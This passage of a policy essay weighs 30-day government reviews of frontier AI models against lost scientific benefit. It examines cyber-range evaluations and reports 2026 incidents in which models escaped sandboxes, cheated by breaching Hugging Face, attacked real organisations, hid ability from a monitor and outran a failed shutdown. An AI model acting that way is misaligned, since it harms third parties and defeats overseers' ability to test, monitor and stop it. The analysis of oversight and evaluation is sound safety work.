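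An opponent of faster approval could also argue that the public gets much of the scientific benefit during the review if the company runs its unreleased models on important open problems and publishes the answers. This works reasonably well for famous problems in mathematics, which anyone can look up, but less well for a chemist with an unusual data set or a historian with a box of letters, because nobody at the company knows their problems exist.

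Delaying release also leaves the strongest tools with one competitor. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, were working on closely related problems when OpenAI launched its Navier–Stokes effort. OpenAI says it started after hearing a rumour that it later connected to the pair. Buckmaster questioned whether the company had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was public, and it acknowledges that the pair reached one of the results first. In either case, a research group using released models was competing with a company that had a better one.

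Selected research access is a stage between internal use and public release, in which a company lets chosen scientists work with an unreleased model. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the theoretical physicist Andrew Strominger and his colleagues made a discovery with a "souped-up" ChatGPT. According to the resulting paper, quoted in a Lean community discussion (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the key formula and a new internal OpenAI model then proved it. The internal model reasoned for about 12 hours.

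Giving selected researchers access during a review could produce a good deal of science, especially if officials let research partners start as early as cyber defenders. But selection may favour scientists with personal connections to the developer. Strominger was sceptical of chatbots until a talented former graduate student took a job at OpenAI, and most physicists have no such connection.

### What outsiders found with released models

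The clearest public discoveries came from people working on old codes. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026) reported that an engineer, Carter Church, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that AI had solved most of the list since mid-September. Outsiders therefore started getting results within a week or two of Astra's launch, and delaying the launch by 30 days would probably have delayed many of those results by about as long.

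Leaving a letter from 1809 unread for another month harmed nobody, but the ciphers show how public access produces discoveries that internal use doesn't. Thousands of people try a model on problems they know well, and a few succeed, though most presumably fail. No company would have come up with the same list of problems, and it would be hard to pick the successful amateurs in advance for a trusted access programme.

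In a more significant example, Buckmaster and Alpöge resolved the forced Euler problem, which asks whether a fluid without viscosity can break down when an outside force acts on it. Willison writes that they worked for almost a year, making extensive use of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Their breakthrough came on 15 August. The Next Web reported that they published their work with Lean proofs that anyone can check by computer.

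The breakthrough came 37 days after GPT-5.6's general release. If Sol was decisive and neither man had it during the limited preview, the restriction delayed an important theorem by up to 13 days. That delay is real but small, and 13 days is probably an overestimate because most of their year had passed before Sol was public. Alpöge's job may also have given him better access to Claude than an ordinary user, so this is not a pure case of discovery with public models.

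Ciphers and theorems are also unusually suitable for AI because their solutions can be readily checked. A correct solution to a cipher produces readable text, and a computer can check a formal proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their group's first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. OpenAI's argument that mathematical ability carries over to other sciences is plausible, but one would expect the best results to come first in mathematics.

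### From a designed protein to a treatment

A delay could matter most in medicine. In late November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code. In the main experiment, which Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, GPT-6.2 designed "minibinders", very small proteins meant to bind to a chosen spot on another protein. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of them to target five human proteins, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

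Of the 35 hits, 18 were against a single target called IL-17A and only one was against TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). Specialist biology models helped by supplying the amino-acid sequences and selecting which designs to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the 10.9% success rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design tool. The comparison is rough, since success depends heavily on the target. A laboratory waiting for GPT-6.2 would still have had other ways to design proteins. GPT-6.2 was unreleased when OpenAI tested it, so this is another discovery from internal use.

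An experiment at Anthropic gives a better idea of what a newer model adds. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how the restricted Mythos Preview and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 ran whole design campaigns with open-source tools and no human help on the design decisions. When each model worked on the same set of targets for 48 hours, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs bound their targets, compared with 22.6% of Opus 4.8's.

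That difference comes to about 16 extra binders among 390 usable designs from each model, which could easily be chance. The models also ran at different reasoning settings. Mythos Preview did better, at 35.1%, when it worked on one target at a time with more computing for each, although the targets were not quite the same. The weaker model's 22.6% is well above the 10% to 15% that eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* gives as typical of industry campaigns. On this task, having a capable agent at all seems to have mattered more than having the newest one, and a laboratory would have lost fairly little by waiting a month for the newest.

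Suppose a laboratory wants a new model to help it turn a molecule that binds to IL-17A into a medicine. IL-17A is a signalling protein involved in inflammation, and existing psoriasis drugs block it. Binding is only the first test the molecule must pass.

| Step | Would the new model help? | Direct effect of a 30-day wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design candidates | Yes, though older models and specialist tools can also do this | Up to 30 days |
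| Make the proteins and test whether they bind | Little; this is laboratory work | None |
| Test specificity, stability and biological activity, and redesign the failures | Yes, for the redesign | Up to 30 days, if the wait falls during a redesign |
| Test safety in animals | Little | None |
| Run trials in people | Perhaps with planning and analysis | Little or none |
| Get the medicines regulator's decision | Perhaps with paperwork | Little or none |

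Developing a drug commonly takes 10 to 15 years, and most candidates fail. A 30-day wait is less than 1% of even 10 years, and it affects only the steps at the top of the table.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues make this point more generally. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, set out an earlier form of this view and compared AI with electricity and the internet.

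Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while others reply that finding drug candidates was never the bottleneck, since clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply, but think the next question is whether drug testing itself can become faster, perhaps with more computer simulation. Extending their argument to the approval of AI models suggests that a government that wants cures sooner would gain more by shortening trials than by shortening a 30-day review. Taking one year off drug testing would save about twelve times as much time as abolishing the review.

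The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that delays add up. If a drug takes ten years from design to pharmacy and the design starts a month late, patients get it a month late, however long the later steps take. For a drug that saves 12,000 lives a year, a month's delay means 1,000 fewer lives saved. The bottleneck argument holds only if a later step absorbs the delay. For instance, if the only suitable trial site is full until March, a candidate that is ready in February starts its trial no sooner than one that is ready in March.

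Whether such a queue exists will vary by project. The reply also depends on the laboratory being unable to start with the model it already has, which the Anthropic experiment gives some reason to doubt. And delaying a project that would have failed anyway harms no patients. The expected delay to patients is therefore one month multiplied by the probability that the new model was necessary and the probability that the resulting drug would have worked and reached patients. Both are probably low for any single project, but there could be a great many projects.

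Releasing a model sooner also lets hospitals, universities and regulators start learning to use it sooner, which matters if that learning takes years. This is some reason for speed, but most of the learning doesn't depend on having the newest version. A hospital that spends a month's delay learning to use the previous model will have lost little when the next one arrives.

Some fields have hardly any such bottleneck. Church needed six hours to read the Napoleonic letter, and nobody had to run a trial afterwards. Software and pure mathematics are more like this, so approving a model a month sooner would bring their benefits almost a month sooner. The case for speed is weaker in most of these fields because a month's delay would not lead to deaths, though computer defence is an important exception.

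People who reject the bottleneck argument put a much higher value on releasing a model a month sooner. Kapoor and colleagues note that many AI chief executives predict a century of progress within the next few years. If AI compressed a century into ten years, each month would bring about ten months of progress at the old rate. Even then, each month of review would lose less than ten months of progress, because the previous models would remain available and companies would still be using the new one internally.

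### What is a month of access worth to researchers?

There doesn't appear to be a published estimate of how much scientists benefit from getting a frontier model sooner. The closest material is on OpenAI's *Science* page, which in November announced free access to its frontier models for 200,000 researchers, and findings from more than 1,800 scientists about how they use ChatGPT, including their self-reported productivity. Self-reports are weak evidence. If they compare working with AI to working without it, they also don't measure the benefit of earlier release, because a researcher waiting for a new model still has the old one.

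Suppose a new model would save each of the 200,000 researchers one hour a week compared with its predecessor. They would then lose about 860,000 hours to a 30-day delay, which is roughly 430 years of full-time work in total but only about four hours per person. If the true saving were ten minutes a week, the loss would be about 70 years of work.

The average could understate or overstate the benefit of an earlier release. Most researchers might gain nothing from the upgrade while a few solve problems that the older model could not, and a single important result could be worth more than all the hours saved. But a later release might delay those results by only a month, and the 2026 results suggest that a company with a strong internal model will sometimes solve such problems first.

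A developer could learn more by giving the next model a month early to a randomly chosen half of the researchers who have signed up for free access, then comparing what the two groups produce. The limited releases of 2026 came close to this experiment, but nobody chose the early users at random.

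## How well can these models break into computer systems, and how reliable are the tests?

The main reason to make researchers wait for a new model is that it may also be able to break into computer systems. Because the American government's tests are classified, the public evidence comes from developers, security companies that work with them, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

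### What the tests measure

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding a flaw and building an exploit for it as separate abilities, because a model can improve much faster at one than at the other.

Exploit-building is easier to score because testers can give the model a known flaw and check automatically whether the model can use it to make the software do something forbidden. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of this kind, and estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

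Flaw-finding is harder to score because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. In May 2026, the month after Mythos Preview appeared, the count was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In the heavily checked code library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

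In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of data in a small system and the model has to break in to retrieve it. This tests particular skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. To test longer attacks, testers build a simulated network called a cyber range. They give the model a goal, such as taking control of the network, and leave it to plan and carry out the attack alone.

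### From a weak network to a strong one in eight months

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete all of them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

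OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, officials can't safely skip the hacking tests for a model whose developer mainly wanted to improve its scientific ability.

AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in.

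GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 70% would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding in all of them.

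The newer model was also much cheaper to run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

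AISI gave the models an objective but no method. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Scientists work in much the same way, which helps explain why the models that do best at research also do well here.

### OpenAI's evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical three months before AISI published these results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence, including tests by Irregular, an outside security company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives more detail on those tests.

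| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without seeing their source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks in several stages | 27% average success | 59% average success |

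Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. This may be the least informative result, because the flaws were already public and OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

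OpenAI therefore assembled 20 V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it couldn't have done by remembering old ones.

The strongest evidence for the rating came from two long trials against widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system, let it run up to 64 helper agents, and supervised only to ensure safety and check the results. Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the released version's protections. Astra adapted its exploit to the released version in another 12 hours. It also broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

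Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. These results are less dramatic than OpenAI's, but they can both be right because the two companies used different targets and perhaps different amounts of computing.

There is some doubt about the rating as it stood in September. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify as Critical by producing exploits against "many" well-defended systems, but the company described only two in detail. A model can also qualify by devising a new kind of attack, which Zero Energy comes closer to testing. AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. The rating was reasonable in September and has better support now.

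### What the test conditions do to the result

Zorz lists the caveats in AISI's technical report. Some make the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice, and others make them look less dangerous.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Effect on the estimate of real danger | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Too high for public use; about right for stolen weights or unprotected internal use | A public user would meet refusals, filters and monitoring |
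| No human or AI team responding to the attack | Too high | Defenders might notice an intruder who is active for 15 hours |
| Setup error in the network | Too high for an attacker starting outside | The models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines |
| Some standard Windows protections off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | Too high against an up-to-date network | The targets were weaker than they could have been |
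| A single, narrow goal | Probably too high | A real attacker also has to steal data or cause damage |
| Small network with no cloud services, old systems or real users | Unclear | Real networks have more defences, but also more forgotten machines and people to deceive |
| No human expert helping, and room for better software and bigger budgets | Too low | A serious attacker could supply all of these |

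Most of these conditions favoured the models, so the results don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-run bank for $168. A rerun with the setup error fixed and a security team on duty would be much more informative. But many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, so the absence of defenders is realistic for them.

The test conditions matter less when comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range, presumably with the same error and no defenders, and never succeeded. Performance on the range therefore improved a great deal between GPT-5.6 Sol's release in July and GPT-6 Astra's in September.

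### Why a test can miss what a model can do

Evaluators often stop too early. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. For shorter tasks, AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A tester who stopped it at 2.5 million, about 3% of the way through, would probably have recorded a failure.

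Refusals can hide ability too. Astra scored 63% on one of OpenAI's biology tests, or 90% if its refusals are counted as correct. OpenAI describes its capability results in general as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more ability.

Another problem is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that a test can no longer tell them apart. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests for this reason, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag challenges may be near that point. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Zero Energy test took five months to build. If that trend continued, the length of task models could complete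 roughly doubled during construction, which would help to explain why the test was solved on the first attempt.

A saturated test can still show whether a model has crossed a threshold below the test's ceiling, but not how far above the threshold the model is. Zero Energy's success rate already fails to separate the two Astra models, although the time and cost still do.

Benchmarks also change while keeping the same name. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%. In Irregular's later comparison with Astra, the same model solved 34 of 226, or 15%. Irregular tested both models on the same version of the benchmark, so its finding about Astra holds. But an official comparing the two published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol might mistakenly conclude that the model had improved by about half.

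The difficulty labels are also uncertain. Irregular labels its challenges by predicted difficulty, yet Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones and only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

### Models that know they are being tested

Once testers have ruled out cheating and memorized answers, a high score is more trustworthy than a low one, because a model could fail on purpose but cannot fake a successful break-in.

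To test whether Astra can hide its ability, OpenAI told it to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was secretly trying to underperform. The test shows that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but not that it does so on its own. Its very high hacking scores suggest that it held little back in those tests.

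Models' ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, which measure what a model chooses to do. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, it did not consider the low rates substantial evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

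Two tests of whether Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task gave quite different results. OpenAI placed tempting but forbidden targets next to very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. AISI simulated a hacking challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

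AISI could not tell how far Astra was acting on a belief that the targets were simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked this out, the 60 runs are much less worrying. OpenAI's result may likewise be less reassuring than it looks, because a model may behave well only because it suspects a trap. OpenAI found some reasoning of this kind in Astra, although it was mostly about whether the task was impossible. Officials who had read only one of these evaluations would have been too confident, in one direction or the other.

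### Changes after the test

Developers often keep training a model after they hand it to testers. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview in the spring, and the number of successful attempts on The Last Ones rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. With so few attempts, the increase could be luck. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI found that some of the public argument over whether Mythos was exceptional came from people comparing scores for different versions without realising it.

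AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November, which left little time for large changes after the tests. Such changes are more likely when officials receive a model a month before launch.

A developer can also change the system around a model after releasing it. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added to its system card an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously with a user's accounts has more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot with the same weights. A review that ends on launch day doesn't cover such agents unless the developer has told officials it plans to build them.

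### Is 30 days enough?

Evaluators do not appear to have agreed on how many days a sound test takes. In 2026, Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning for only two of them. AISI said it had limited time to study how well monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, and it could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. Both groups said these limits weakened their conclusions, so a few days is probably too short for questions about behaviour.

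OpenAI took 25 days to settle its own rating of Astra, despite having full access to the model. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was. It was also strengthening safeguards during that period. The government's maximum is similar, at 30 days.

Running the tests takes little of this time. Twelve attempts at Zero Energy by GPT-6 Astra would take about 21 days if run one after another, but only a few days if run in parallel. The twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost roughly $2,000 in total. It takes people longer to check the records for cheating and setup errors, and to repeat whatever went wrong. They also have to contain the models, since AISI has investigated unexpected behaviour in an exercise covering seven models and 122 runs.

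Thirty days is therefore enough to run a good set of existing tests and repeat some of them, but it is far too short to design a new cyber range if the model beats the old one in the first week. Building the next test in advance would probably give a government stronger evidence than extending the review to 40 days, without making anyone wait longer.

### Which mistake is likelier?

Officials would hold back safe models if they treated Zero Energy as a test of the product that customers get. The test runs models with their safeguards off and no defenders present, so every leading model may soon look too dangerous to release, even those whose safeguards work well.

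A low test score does not prove that a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet in July it and a more capable model had taken part in the breach of Hugging Face. A real company can be easier to break into than a test range that specialists spent months securing.

Nobody has published figures on how often officials clear a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, but the first mistake looks more likely at present. Testers are unlikely to miss a leading model's ability to hack. They could more easily miss a weakness in its safeguards, or behavior that appears only outside the laboratory, because the evidence comes from short evaluations that models often recognize as possible tests. Officials also rarely hold a model back for long because of a doubt. Within three weeks, they cleared both of the models they are known to have restricted in 2026. They may not discover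 that they wrongly cleared a model until it has broken into something, whereas they can correct a mistaken hold through more testing.

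## What do the incidents of 2026 tell a regulator?

In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are the most obvious argument for slower approval, but in almost every case the model was still with its developer or with testers, and a decision about public release doesn't control what developers and testers do.

An incident may show that a model is good at hacking, that it tends to exceed its instructions, that the testers failed to isolate it, or that nobody noticed in time. A regulator has to separate these because each needs a different remedy. For example, holding back a release does not fix a poorly isolated test network.

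### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed off, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test they were taking. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained administrator-level control of a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

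Fortune (2026) reported a total of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

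OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, made repairs and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

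The alert that led OpenAI to the breach came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. Without knowing who was responsible, Hugging Face had already detected and contained the intrusion, published an account of it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

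The breach is evidence of all four problems. The agents were skilled enough to find and use flaws that nobody had known about, and they were inclined to cheat. OpenAI found that models cheated and probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on, because training had sometimes rewarded them for answers they got by cheating.

Hard tasks made this worse. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Unsolved scientific problems are similar, since nobody knows beforehand whether the permitted methods are enough to solve them. Developers who want models to do original research will keep giving them such problems.

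### Claude models in a contractor's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. All six took place in environments built by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

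In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

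None of this took much skill. Anthropic describes weak passwords and other basic openings, so a capability threshold would have given poor warning. By the time of its report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had been told that everything was simulated. It withdrew that judgement on 9 September and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

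The research model's restraint also looks less impressive than it did in July. When Anthropic reran that episode from various points, the model continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular's tests of other developers' models had the same weakness. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website in a misconfigured Irregular test, again because the site shared a name with the fictional target. Meta also had a case with the same contractor.

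### An incident in a government's own test

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident, during a routine test that began on 25 July. The institute gave the models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack, but did not specify how they could use the internet. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, both attempts to find a way into the test network through outside services. A model from another developer was responsible for the rest, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's test.

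Detection worked much better here. Security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

Both models had already been released, Sol to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations. The test also shows that review itself can be dangerous. Tests of ability run with the safeguards off, so every additional agency that tests a model gives it another place to escape from. A government that demands more testing needs to contain its own tests at least as well as it expects companies to.

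### The incidents that came out later

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, counted dozens of further incidents that OpenAI had acknowledged since July. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. On 16 September OpenAI published six cases, the first under a new disclosure process. It published four more a month later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company rated two of the four critical but had taken months to discover them.

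Outsiders found some of the evidence first. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that researchers had found 18,000 messages on a German wiki, posted publicly over six weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

The table shows what the main incidents are evidence of.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester found it | What it is mainly evidence of |
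|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19–20 July, after earlier alerts | Strong ability, cheating, weak isolation and slow detection |
| Claude models in Irregular's tests | From January | 24 July; the fourth in August | Recklessness, an open connection and very slow detection; little about ability |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's tests | Not disclosed | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | An open connection |
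| UK AI Security Institute's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Overstepping when instructions were vague |
| OpenAI models and Australian government sites | June | Mid-August | Overstepping, weak isolation and slow detection |
| OpenAI agent reaching a public chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Weak isolation and a failed shutdown |

Slow detection is the most consistent problem among the incidents before August. Weak isolation appears in nearly every row of the table. Only the Hugging Face breach is strong evidence of exceptional hacking skill.

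### What does one run in 23,500 mean?

Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. By September it had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found seven bad runs, or about one in 69 million. The models had not changed. The rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of records, many from tests unrelated to hacking.

A regulator would learn more from how often a model attacks when it has both an opportunity and a reason to. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident in which the model could finish the task only by going outside the task's limits. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These figures have a weakness too, because Anthropic designed the situation to provoke the behaviour. The newer models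 also acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was.

Neither number is a forecast of what happens after release. If customers started a million agent runs a day, a rate of one in 23,500 would mean about 43 attacks on real organisations a day, but the actual number would probably be far lower because customers' models run with safeguards and few customers ask for a hacking exercise. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked the three incidents it first reported.

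The runs aren't independent, since four of the first six were attacks on the same company in the same exercise. The counts also depend on how hard a company looks, so a regulator who ranked developers by reported incidents would reward those that never checked. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in the summer that two companies' disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. Many more cases have emerged since, but mostly from the same two companies, which have searched their records and published what they found.

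### OpenAI stops training twice

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

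Before resuming, OpenAI strengthened the isolation around code written by models. It also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and tool-use testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

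Anthropic argued at the time that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is fair for its public products, but Anthropic had switched those guardrails off in the tests where its models broke into real systems, and it had stopped all hacking tests on 23 July. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that when the company resumed, it had new rules for outside testers and was moving 150 product engineers onto security.

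OpenAI's August repairs held for about three weeks after the large run restarted. On 20 September, an agent doing a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. No serious harm seems to have followed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes, but OpenAI's ability to respond had not improved as much.

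OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It then moved frontier training into environments with no live internet connection and had its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found weaknesses, including ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI says that by November a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company still doesn't promise that the barriers will hold against more capable models.

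The two pauses show that a leading developer can stop important training for a week or two and stay in business. They also show the weakness of leaving the decision to the developer. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to restart, and after the first pause it restarted before it was safe.

### Would approval at release have prevented any of this?

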